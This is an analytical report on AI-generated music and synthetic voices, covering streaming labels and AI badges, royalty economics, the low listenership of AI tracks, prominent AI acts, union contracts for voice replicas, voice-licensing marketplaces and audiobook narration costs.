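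In August Spotify announced a second badge, this one for "AI Personas", which are artist profiles that present a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Artists can declare the persona themselves, or Spotify's reviewers can apply a "Likely AI Persona" badge, which the artist can appeal.

 The company says the badge describes the artist's identity and not how anyone made the music.

Read literally, the rule would not label someone who uploads Suno songs under their own name and photograph as an AI Persona, but it might label a human singer who generates a portrait because they can't afford a photographer. Complete Music Update (2026) expected some real artists to get the badge by mistake. In practice, Spotify seems to check the music as well. SubmitHub quotes a statement to The Guardian that Spotify uses human reviewers and AI-assisted tools to find supposedly human profiles that upload AI-generated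 tracks.

A badge matters mainly because of what the platform does with it. Spotify keeps AI Personas out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener shows interest, such as by following one. Deezer does the same with every track its detector identifies as fully AI-generated. TIDAL said in June that it would also stop paying royalties on AI-generated music. Spotify says it has taken 50 million spam and low-quality tracks out of recommendations, but it has not necessarily removed them from the service (Holt, 2026, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*).

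Exclusion protects even listeners who never read labels, but it also discourages honesty. An uploader who declares an AI Persona loses most chances of reaching new listeners, while one who doesn't loses them only if Spotify notices. Spotify shows listeners whether the artist declared the persona or reviewers identified it, but this is a mild penalty because the owner of an invented singer can start again under another name.

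### Certificates of humanity

A label that marks AI music leaves the origin of all other music in doubt, so independent artists and labels increasingly describe their music as "Human-First". In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, a co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, argues that this label is currently worthless as a signal because anyone can type it. Once it starts to attract buyers, people with AI songs have a reason to use it too. Likewise, in the pricing example, if every uploader claims to be human, the claim carries no information and the price returns to $8.24.

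Zhu points out that organic food has paid inspectors, and proposes a cheaper arrangement for music. A neutral body would maintain the definition, and musicians would state at upload which parts a person performed, under a contract that lets the distributor close the account of anyone who lies. The threat works only if somebody catches the lie, and Zhu doubts that any detector can be trusted. The Chicago results are more encouraging about detectors. A system that combined sworn statements, identity checks and spot checks by a detector would be much harder to abuse than one that used any of the three alone.

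The advertising agency TBWA\Chiat\Day LA has created a certificate called Played by Humans for songs that pass a scan for AI traces. The scan has covered more than 1.6 million tracks, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026). The certificate can be no more reliable than the scan.

Shops and broadcasters can also make the promise for everything they carry. Bandcamp and Qobuz refuse fully AI-generated music, and Beatport has said it will too. In November 2025 the American radio group iHeartMedia promised listeners that its stations would be "guaranteed human", without AI presenters or songs by synthetic singers that pass for people. A shop has more to lose from a broken promise than an anonymous uploader does, so its promise is more credible. But its staff have the same difficulty as everyone else in telling whether a file is AI-generated.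 Bandcamp, for instance, uses SubmitHub's software to check.

### Presence on a stage

Concertgoers can see that a person is in front of them without needing a certificate. Physical presence is the only kind of verification that buyers do themselves, at the moment of sale. It can still fail, because the person on stage may be miming, as Milli Vanilli did. It also covers only that night's performance. A singer who sounds good in a club probably sang on the record too, but the concert doesn't prove it.

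Seeing a song performed live doesn't show who wrote it either. "Through My Soul", an AI-generated song credited to an invented singer named Enlly Blue, has passed 11 million views on YouTube. The composer Adrian Younge thought the recording was constructed rather than performed, so he had his ensemble and the vocalist Loren Oden play the song live in Los Angeles, and later added it to his touring set.

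### Where the line falls for mixed work

Younge's version would pass any detector, because it contains no synthetic sound. Many other recordings contain AI audio that people have modified. SubmitHub's software classified 15.3% of music released in July 2026 this way, and another 23.2% as fully AI-generated. A label has to classify the modified songs as either human or AI, and each scheme draws the line in a different place.

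| Scheme | What triggers the label or refusal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| RIAA and IFPI, "AI-Generated" | AI lead vocals, AI key instruments, or a whole track from a prompt | Label or distributor |
| RIAA and IFPI, "AI-Assisted" | AI in places, with people performing lead vocals and instruments | Label or distributor |
| Apple Music | AI made a "material portion", without a stated threshold | Label or distributor |
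| Spotify, "AI Persona" | A photorealistic invented identity | Artist or Spotify |
| SubmitHub | A score of 85% or more for likely AI | Detector |
| TuneCore | Signs of an unlicensed generator, possibly in only part of the track | Detector and reviewers |

If someone writes a lyric about their own divorce and has Suno sing it, the record industry's label would be "AI-Generated", since Smithsonian Magazine's *AI music is already here* confirms that an AI lead vocal is enough. SubmitHub would refuse the song, and it says that writing the lyrics earns no exemption. Spotify would have no reason to apply its badge if the writer's own face is on the profile. Apple's treatment would depend on how the distributor interprets "material".

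The RIAA and IFPI line is the most useful one for a buyer who pays for performance, because it depends on who sang and played the main parts. It is strict enough that a record with a real singer over an AI band would carry the same "AI-Generated" mark as a song made entirely from a prompt, and would presumably sell at the same discount. A record with a human singer and band could use AI for the backing vocals and strings and still qualify as "AI-Assisted". The two labels therefore give a lead singer a reason to keep a human guitarist, but no reason to hire backing vocalists. Apple's single label would treat these two records alike if the distributor judged the AI parts material in both.

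## How AI-generated releases have fared on streaming services

A song that passes every check earns money only when people play it. Streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, so a song's earnings depend partly on how much other music people play. AI music can therefore reduce human musicians' income even if no listener prefers it.

### How a service divides the money

Spotify and most of its competitors set aside roughly two thirds of their revenue each month for rights holders. A track's payout is this pool multiplied by its stream share, which is its portion of all plays that month.

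Suppose a small streaming service divides $7,000 in royalties each month in proportion to plays, and its subscribers play human songs a million times a month. Then some subscribers start leaving AI-generated sleep music on overnight, which adds 50,000 plays. They play just as much human music as before, but the pool hasn't grown, so human musicians now get 1,000,000 ÷ 1,050,000 of it, or $6,667. The other $333 goes to whoever uploaded the sleep music, although nobody chose it over a human performance.

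Fraudsters exploit the same royalty formula by using software to play songs. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with taking more than $10 million in royalties this way. According to the indictment, Smith calculated that 1,040 fake accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 plays, worth about $3,300 a day at half a cent a play. That many plays of one song would have looked suspicious, so Smith spread them over hundreds of thousands of songs that an AI company helped to supply. Human recordings would have been hard to obtain in such numbers.

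Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. AI tracks that hardly anyone plays therefore earn nothing from the royalty pool, however many there are. Obscure human musicians also lose royalties under this rule.

### AI music in Spotify's catalogue

The best evidence on what happens to AI tracks after release comes from the University of Chicago study that also tested distributors. In December 2025 the activist group Anna's Archive published data on nearly all of Spotify's catalogue. Wu and colleagues took the tracks released since January 2024 and searched for them on Deezer, which labels albums that contain AI music. They matched 40.7 million tracks.

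In January 2024, less than 1% of each week's new tracks were AI-generated. In the week of November 3, 2025, the share was just over 40%, with 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human ones and about 60,000 that could not be classified. By then, AI tracks made up 5.1% of the whole catalogue.

Few AI-generated releases found listeners. The table shows how many plays tracks gained between January and May 2026. "Negligible" means fewer than 1,000 plays; Spotify doesn't publish counts below that.

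| Plays gained | AI tracks | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| 100,000 or more | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 million or more | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Human tracks' advantage over AI tracks grows at higher play counts. A human track was about twice as likely as an AI track to reach 1,000 plays, ten times as likely to reach 100,000 and a hundred times as likely to reach 10 million. Because big hits earn most of the money, human and AI tracks differ much more in income than in how many get played at all.

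Wu and colleagues estimate that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties over those five months, or $13.4 million. AI tracks made up 5.1% of all tracks, so the average AI track earned about $1.40, roughly one eighteenth of the $25 or so that the average human track earned.

That ratio is rough. Rounding in the 0.3% figure alone could put it between one fifteenth and one twenty-first. The estimate treats every play as equally valuable, although a play by a subscriber in Norway earns far more than one in India, and it assumes that the pool was as large as in an average month of 2025. Spotify had also already deleted more than 75 million spam tracks, which would have lowered the AI average. Finally, the average describes very few actual tracks, because the typical track earned nothing, whether it was made by AI or by people.

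Releasing AI-generated tracks can still be profitable. Subscribing to Suno and a cheap distributor for a year costs about $126 and allows 6,000 releases, or about two cents each. A track with 6,000 plays a month earns around $200 a year, enough to cover the cost of all 6,000 releases. Most mass uploaders don't have even one track that popular, but uploading costs so little that low earnings are unlikely to stop them.

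Listeners also seem less loyal to AI acts. After a human musician's first big hit, the median daily plays of their later tracks were 16 times those of their earlier ones, compared with only 5 times for AI acts. This fits the experiment in which people who enjoyed an AI song were reluctant to explore the artist further. But the researchers defined a big hit as one in the top 1% of its own category, and AI hits by that definition have far fewer plays than human ones. They would therefore bring in fewer new fans even if listeners were equally loyal to both.

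### Apple Music and Deezer

AI music's share of listening on Apple Music is similarly small. Oliver Schusser put it at less than 0.5% in an April 2026 interview, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. In an open letter to the industry in May, Apple said the share of plays was "significantly less than 1%", according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

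By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for 1–3% of plays, which looks higher than on Apple and Spotify, but Deezer also found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still applies, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15–0.45% of all plays, close to the figures for the other two services.

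Deezer leaves fraudulent plays out of its royalty calculations, so bots take money from musicians only when the company fails to detect them. Apple similarly redistributed the royalties from about 2 billion manipulated plays in 2025, according to ETtoday's *AI音樂量暴增但收聽不到0.5% Apple Music年底前強制標註AI生成內容* (2026), though that total includes plays of human recordings as well as AI ones.

Deezer's figures don't quite support Wendel's conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, because the figures count plays rather than uploaders. A few people with bots could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

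### The releases that found an audience

Ten AI acts had earned an estimated $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube by July 2026, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*. The estimate comes from Kapwing, which sells AI editing software and so benefits from publicity about AI music's success. Even if the true total is half that, a few acts clearly have real audiences, and their histories give some idea of what happens when listeners learn that the music is AI-generated.

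The Velvet Sundown released two albums of psychedelic rock in the summer of 2025. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that many listeners found the songs through Discover Weekly, Spotify's automated playlist of suggestions. The band had about 500,000 monthly listeners at the end of June, when journalists began to ask whether its members existed, and more than a million within about a week. The press scrutiny apparently increased the audience at first. But the monthly figure includes everyone who played a song once out of curiosity, so the rise is weak evidence of how many people kept listening.

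Xania Monet's success did not depend on hiding that the singer is synthetic. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs. In September 2025 Jones signed with Hallwood Media after a bidding contest with offers that reportedly reached $3 million. Billboard estimated that the songs had earned about $52,000 in the preceding two months. Hallwood was therefore paying for growth it hoped to see, and its offer doesn't measure what listeners would pay. Radio programmers, at least, were willing to play a singer they knew was synthetic. That November, weeks after news reports had explained how Jones made it, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Billboard's airplay chart for adult R&B stations.

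Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" reached number one on a chart of paid country downloads, which few people still buy. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) notes that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart. A few thousand enthusiasts, or one determined promoter, could put a song at the top.

Better evidence of real popularity is "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), a folk-pop song credited to a singer called Jacub. In January 2026 it led Spotify's daily ranking in Sweden and passed 5 million plays, but Sweden's record industry association kept it off the official chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind it objected that experienced songwriters had written it and used AI as a tool.

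The best-documented American hit of 2026 suspected of being AI-generated is "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper already well known as a member of Shoreline Mafia. The synth-pop song, with a vaguely British vocal, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that listeners suspected AI even before the release, and that Fenix Flexin and the song's producer denied it. In July the producer Medasin showed how easily a generator called Treblo could reproduce the vocal style. Fenix Flexin published the separate instrument and vocal tracks as proof that the song was not AI-generated, but Medasin demonstrated that software can extract such tracks from a finished song. Treblo then released a detector for its own output, which rated "Rubberz" as very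 likely made with Treblo.

On August 7, Catlin (2026) reported in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* that Fenix Flexin had admitted using AI. The rapper claimed it had played no part in the recording process and warned people to "keep up with the times or get left behind". The song had climbed the chart while the accusations were public, so suspicion alone didn't put off enough people to stop it. But fans could still believe the denials during those months. The number who kept playing the song after August would be a much better test, because the rapper had admitted using AI by then.

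Fenix Flexin's months of denial suggest he expected that admitting to AI use would hurt him. The rapper Tyga, who also admitted to using AI on an album in 2026, gave a different reason for keeping quiet, comparing it to a magician not explaining a trick. In a second survey by Deezer and Ipsos, published in November 2026, 60% of streaming users said major charts should not include fully AI-generated tracks alongside human ones. Of all respondents, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

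In July 2026 the three major record companies and leading independents proposed common rules for music charts (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). A song would qualify only if a person mainly created it, any AI tool involved was licensed, and nobody had manipulated its plays. In August Australia barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its official charts while an AI-made variation of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" was spreading (Rock 102, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). Rules like these may protect human musicians, but they also mean that the absence of AI songs from a chart is not evidence of low demand.

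### Why few people play AI tracks

Factors other than listeners rejecting AI music explain most of the gap between its share of new tracks (40%) and its share of the money (0.3%).

The most obvious one is age, since new tracks of any kind compete with decades of older recordings. Wu and colleagues allow a fairer comparison by counting modest hits, which are tracks with at least 6,000 plays a month. They found 8,475 new AI tracks at that level in the most recent month they studied, compared with a monthly average of about 72,000 new human tracks in late 2025. AI tracks were about a tenth of new hits but nearly half of the new releases that the researchers could classify, so a new AI track was about one seventh as likely to become a hit as a new human one. The figures don't cover exactly the same dates, but a sevenfold gap is still far smaller than the headline shares suggest.

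Poor average quality explains some of the rest. Fewer than 3% of AI acts release more than 30 tracks a month, and by October 2025 they produced most AI music. One had uploaded over 60,000 tracks. Some covered more than a dozen genres, which suggests that they were hoping for a lucky hit. These acts supplied only 21% of the AI hits. The other AI acts supplied the remaining 79% from fewer than half of the tracks, so their tracks became hits at more than a fifth of the human rate.

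Promotion also matters, because the human average includes stars backed by record labels, while AI tracks usually have no one promoting them. According to Spotify, the three major record companies and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, supplied about 70% of its plays in 2024. Excluding those plays cuts the average human track's earnings by about 70%, which narrows the gap with AI tracks from eighteenfold to about fivefold. These corrections overlap, so they shouldn't be multiplied together, but each one shrinks the gap considerably.

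Exclusion from recommendations looks like another strong candidate, since people are unlikely to hear a song that a service never suggests. AI music made up only 1.2% of the 33 million tracks linked by Spotify's recommendations. Wu and colleagues simulated 500,000 people who started with a popular human song and followed the recommendations for an hour. Only 4.4% of them met an AI track, but after an AI track there was a 39% chance that the next one was also AI-made. Wu and colleagues take the 1.2% as a sign that listeners prefer human music, but this reasoning is circular, because the system learns from what people play and also selects what they hear.

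Deezer had kept AI tracks out of its recommendations since 2025. Spotify had no such policy in the months that Wu and colleagues studied, since its exclusion of AI Personas began only in September 2026. Yet genuine listening to AI tracks was a fraction of 1% on both. If exclusion were the main cause of the low listening, Deezer's share should be clearly lower than Spotify's. But the two companies measure different things and Deezer's fraud rate is approximate, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

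Fraud works in the opposite direction. It inflates AI listening, so removing it makes the real audience smaller, as it did with Deezer's figures.

The statistics also understate the AI share because they count undetected AI music as human. Wu and colleagues made 20 songs with Suno and disguised them by compressing the files, shifting the pitch, adding reverb or passing them through another neural network. Deezer's detector missed all 20. People whose AI songs earn a lot of money have the most reason to disguise them, so the hidden songs are probably more popular than the ones detectors catch. Still, if detectors missed as many AI plays as they found, the AI share on Spotify would rise only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

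In Deezer's November survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, yet 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track in their libraries. This is weak evidence of a much larger hidden audience, because a single track is enough for a library to be counted. If each person had saved 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, an AI share of just 0.17% would put at least one in 57% of libraries. Earlier in 2026, the share of libraries with at least one AI track was 43%, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. On the same assumptions, the AI share of saved songs rose by about half within months.

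A real shortfall remains after all these corrections, perhaps fivefold, but it isn't evidence of a human premium. Spotify put no general label on AI tracks in early 2026 and most people can't recognise them by ear, so knowledge of their origin can't have kept listeners away from most of those tracks. Duller songs and the lack of an artist to follow are likelier causes.

Listeners' attachment to an artist partly reflects a preference for human performers, but it mostly helps musicians who already have fans. A new singer without fans competes on roughly equal terms with the better AI acts.

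Two changes could soon provide better evidence. Apple's "Made With AI" label would let researchers compare a song's plays before and after listeners could see the label. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results. In its latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music, and the share who use the switch will show how many act on that preference when it takes a little effort.

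Deezer's clean-up plans could make later comparisons harder to interpret. In July it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). This would remove most unplayed AI tracks, so the average remaining AI track would look much more popular even if it gained no listeners.

### Background music

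People who want music for sleeping, studying or playing in the background at a café have little reason to care who made it, and streaming pays well for that kind of listening. Someone who plays an album generates about 12 streams. Someone who leaves two-minute tracks on for eight hours while sleeping generates 240, so the sleep music gets 20 times the stream share.

Human composers were taking advantage of listeners not noticing who made their music long before AI could make good music. In 2024 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter revealed that the composer Johan Röhr had released more than 2,700 pieces on Spotify under over 650 invented names. Together they had about 15 billion plays, more than most pop stars ever reach. Few listeners probably noticed that these artists were all one man. The journalist Liz Pelly has described how Spotify filled some of its mood playlists with inexpensive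 music from production companies, much of it under made-up artist names.

In this market, the performer's identity had almost no value even when the performer was human. Listeners stayed when an unknown musician replaced the pianists they might have expected, so they are unlikely to leave if the replacement is software. The relaxation experiment supports this, because labels, whether true or false, hardly affected which tracks people thought worked better. Musicians who follow Röhr would have to win on quality or price, and they can't match two cents a track.

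Streaming services have begun to change their royalty formulas instead of relying on listeners' preferences. In 2024 Spotify cut what it pays for recordings of rain and white noise. Deezer had gone further in 2023, when it agreed with Universal Music to stop paying royalties on noise tracks and to give double weight to plays of artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different people. It doubled the weight again when listeners had searched for a song themselves. This is the closest thing streaming has to a premium price, but it depends on an artist's popularity rather than on whether the artist is human, so an AI singer with 500 regular listeners could also qualify.

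## What licensed and synthetic voices pay performers

Voice work shows most directly how AI affects performers' pay, because advertisers, game studios and publishers pay for individual voices, whereas streaming subscribers don't. A client may want a performance, which is hours of a person's work at a microphone. It may want an identity, which is the right to use a voice that audiences already know. Or it may only want a sound, which can be any pleasant voice that reads the words correctly.

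A bank that hires Michael Caine for a television advertisement gets the sound of a voice, a famous identity and a human performance. A bank that hires an unknown actor for its phone menu wants only the sound, but until recently it had to pay for a performance to get it. Software can now supply a pleasant voice for almost nothing, which lowers the unknown actor's fee. Software can also clone Caine's voice, so he can license it to more clients than he could record for. Pay for performing holds up only where somebody cares that a person did the work, and the human premium covers only that pay. It excludes, for example, $50,000 that a star collects for the use of a clone, because the star did not perform.

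### "Heart on My Sleeve"

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and the Weeknd, though neither had taken part. Ghostwriter had reportedly written and sung the song, then used AI to make the vocals sound like theirs. Within two weeks the song had about 15 million views on TikTok and 600,000 plays on Spotify. Universal Music, which releases both singers' records, then got the streaming services to remove it.

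So a person did perform the song, and Ghostwriter took two singers' identities. The same performance in an unknown singer's voice would surely have drawn far less attention.

Universal's legal position was weaker than the quick removal suggests. Copyright protects recordings and compositions but not voices, and the song was new. Universal's notice to YouTube reportedly relied on a short sample of a producer's spoken tag. In 1988 a US appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her after she turned down the job. A jury awarded her $400,000, but the court's ruling covered only distinctive, widely known voices. In 2024 Tennessee gave every individual a property right in their voice.

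Unknown performers need that kind of law more than Drake does. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They later sued the AI company Lovo, alleging that it had cloned their voices and sold them under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims but allowed their claims under the state's privacy and consumer laws, and for breach of contract, to proceed.

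Strong identity rights can also hurt unknown performers. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of copying her voice for its assistant. OpenAI replied that the voice was another actress's natural voice, but withdrew it anyway. If OpenAI's account is right, an unnamed performer lost a job because she sounded like Johansson.

### What a replica costs under union contracts

SAG-AFTRA has mostly tried to let its members license replicas of themselves without letting the replicas become cheap substitutes for them. The table lists the main terms the union has agreed to.

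| Agreement | Minimum pay | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrativ, audio advertisements (2024) | The union minimum for an audio commercial | For each advertisement |
| Ethovox, base voice model (2024) | $563 for the first hour, plus a share of 3.6% of revenue | Once, for as long as Ethovox uses the model |
| Commercials (2025) | 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use fees | For specifically described uses |
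| Video games (2025) | One session fee per 300 lines | For specifically described uses |
| Film and television (2023) | The same as for an original performance | For each replica, before use |

The union's first agreement with a voice company was with Replica Studios, an Australian startup that made synthetic voices for games. Replica promised consent and fair pay, but the rates were never public. It closed on June 30, 2025, after failing to become profitable, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025). Ethical licensing may have raised its costs, but Replica was also competing with much better-funded companies.

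Narrativ connects advertisers with actors who have made replicas of their voices. Actors can set any price above the union's minimum, as The Star's *Hollywood union strikes deal for advertisers to replicate actors' voices with AI* (2024) reported. They see the draft advertisement before deciding whether to accept it, and Narrativ must delete the replica if they leave, according to SAG-AFTRA.

Ethovox is the only company in the table that pays actors for their sound without licensing their identity, because its model learns from many actors and must not sound like any of them. SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) sets a rate of $148 for each half hour after the first hour, and an actor who records for ten hours earns $3,227. The actors also share at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue in proportion to their hours. If 100 actors record ten hours each and the model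 brings in $1 million, each gets at least $360. The union can audit the company's books. The agreement was due to expire on October 31, 2025, unless both sides extended it.

Commercials have the strictest pay rules. Advertisers pay a session fee for the recording, then use fees for as long as the advertisement runs. SAG-AFTRA (2025) lists a minimum of 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica gives a new performance, plus the same use fees a person would get. Use fees are often much larger than session fees. A voice-over costs at least $7,500 for a year on streaming platforms, whether or not the actor came to the studio. An advertiser therefore saves nothing on minimum fees by choosing a replica, and would choose one mainly for speed or convenience.

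The video-game contract ended a strike that began in July 2024 and was largely about AI. It counts a line as about ten words, and a session fee buys roughly 3,000 words of replica speech, or 20 minutes, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). A strike suspends performers' consent to replica use, but a studio can keep using a replica already built into a game to generate speech live. A studio must also send performers a report within 90 days of release showing which characters used a replica and how the studio calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Actors would otherwise have no practical way to count the lines.

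One of the contract's two weak points is its minimum fee for speech that a game generates live, so that a character can answer whatever the player says. The minimum is 7.5 times scale, the union's basic rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The same money would buy 2,250 lines at the ordinary replica rate. A character who talks with a million players will speak far more lines than that, so if the fee covers a whole game, the studio pays almost nothing per line.

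The minimum also depends on where the recordings came from. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that a studio and an actor can agree on any rate for a replica built without union recordings, unless the replica speaks live. So a studio could make much the same voice from an actor's podcast and offer less than the minimum, though the actor could refuse.

Consent to an AI copy of a voice doesn't protect other actors who would have done the work. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with the permission of the late actor's family. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint against a subsidiary of the game's publisher for using the AI voice without bargaining. Other actors had been paid to imitate Jones's Vader in earlier games, and the union wanted to protect their work.

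### Performers who do not exist

A producer could avoid replica fees by inventing a performer who resembles nobody in particular, which SAG-AFTRA calls a synthetic performer. The commercials contract forbids producers from using one mainly to save money, and those who do must pay what a human would have earned. Even a permitted synthetic performer who appears on camera with a human costs 1.5 session fees plus any use fees. The money goes to the union's benefit funds because no performer did the job.

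The union was expected to seek a similar payment, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, from film studios in 2026. The studios would not accept it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. They agreed instead not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play unless it brings "significant additional value". The producer must show this by comparing the synthetic performer with a human and with a replica of a human, and must bargain with the union first. If they can't agree, an arbitrator may award more than a human would have earned.

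Neither side defined "significant additional value", so the first arbitration will probably matter more than the wording. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and expects the process to take about a month, which would be expensive for a producer who has booked a soundstage. The contract also bars studios from using replicas to replace striking actors, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that more than 91% of voting members approved the contract.

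### Three cents per thousand characters

Outside these contracts, the most visible market for ordinary voices is the ElevenLabs Voice Library, where people upload clones of their voices and earn a fee each time a customer uses them to generate speech. ElevenLabs (2026) reports payments of more than $22 million, half of it in the latest six months, and more than 10,400 people earning. That is an average of about $1,060 each for the half year, or $176 a month.

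Most people probably earn less than that, because a few earn much more. ElevenLabs describes a British audiobook producer, Simon Patrick, who makes a full-time living from his voice, and an animation actress, Jessica Anne Bogart, who has earned more there than in the previous five years of her acting career. The company chose these examples, and it gives no amount for Bogart, whose acting income may have been small. It also reports that customers who found her voice there have hired her for live sessions, which is some evidence that a replica can advertise a performer.

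According to ElevenLabs, its default rate for voice owners in 2025 was around $0.03 per 1,000 characters, so a ten-minute script earned the owner about 27 cents. Voices with rare qualities could earn up to $0.20 per 1,000. Owners earn money only when paying customers use their voices. The default rate now depends on how much notice, up to two years, owners give before withdrawing a voice (ElevenLabs, *Payouts*).

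These rates allow a rough estimate of how much audio the marketplace produces. If every customer had paid the lowest rate, $11 million would represent about 6.8 million hours of speech in six months. At the highest rate, it would represent about 1 million. At $250 per finished hour, a fairly typical American audiobook rate, $11 million would pay for only 44,000 hours of human work. Voice workers as a group therefore lost more than they gained if the marketplace replaced one paid hour of human work for every 23 hours it generated at the highest rate, or one for about every 150 at the lowest.

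Nobody would probably have paid a person to record most of this audio, and many of the jobs it did replace would have paid less than $250 an hour. But the people who gain are also different from those who lose. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, earns money from the marketplace, where he has 20 voices in the library. He uses ElevenLabs for nearly all the commercials, promotions and station identifiers he produces, and the announcers he might otherwise have hired do not share his marketplace earnings.

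### Famous voices

ElevenLabs runs a separate marketplace for famous voices. It opened with 28, including Michael Caine's and Liza Minnelli's, and the rights holder must approve each commercial use, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*. Clients settle terms directly with the rights holder, so the prices are private.

Some of these listings have little to do with a performer. The Decoder reports that Mark Twain and Alan Turing are among the voices recreated from archival recordings, but no recording of either man speaking is known to survive, so a client who licenses them is paying for the name. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* also lists Megatron, the villain of the Transformers franchise. The toy company Hasbro owns that character, so the licensing fees for a voice that an actor made famous can go to somebody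 else.

### Record companies and music generators

Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio with a licensing agreement in October 2025, and Warner did the same with Suno the following month. On September 9, 2026, Suno released new models in partnership with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno is retiring its older models, as it agreed in the Warner settlement (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

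Suno says its v6 models contain no music from Universal or Sony. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that part of Suno's revenue goes to the partner labels, which decide how much to pass on to artists. The companies have published neither the financial terms nor a list of the artists who consented, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical singer will receive a meaningful sum or a few cents. Session players and backing vocalists can expect even less, because they usually took a single fee for the recording and own no share of it.

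These licences also weaken some distributors' restrictions on AI music. Believe has licensed Suno's new models, so the ban on unlicensed generators at Believe's TuneCore should no longer stop a song made entirely with them. The rule protects the owners of recordings, but it gives human singers no advantage over synthetic voices from licensed generators.

Universal has launched a music platform with ElevenLabs. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such deals as a way to turn the targets of lawsuits into paying customers, and as a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious once they can play with it. If they do, the AI discount will shrink, which would benefit a company that owns a catalogue more than a singer who sells performances.

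### Audiobooks

Audiobooks are the closest thing to a market test of verified human performance. Listeners choose individual titles, listings name the narrator, and the main shops label synthetic narration. Apple Books has sold books with "digital narration" since January 2023. Audible, whose production marketplace required human narrators, began listing books read by a "Virtual Voice" later that year. Spotify has accepted books narrated with ElevenLabs since February 2025, with a notice in the description. The label is most reliable when the shop supplies the voice, as Audible and Apple do, and otherwise depends largely on the publisher's honesty.

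Human narration costs far more than synthetic narration. Patrick put the price of an audiobook of his daughter's first novel with a human narrator at more than $3,000. The manuscript had 70,000 words, or about seven and a half hours at a normal reading pace, so the price was about $400 per finished hour, including production. A finished hour is an hour of the final recording, which takes several hours to prepare, record and correct. ElevenLabs says that independent authors make full-length audiobooks with marketplace voices for less than $100, or about $13 per finished hour for a book of this length.

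A narrator on $250 per finished hour would earn about $1,900 for this novel. The owner of a marketplace voice would get about $12 at the default rate and need more than 150 such books to match the narrator. But the owner does no extra work for each book, and a popular voice could easily read thousands.

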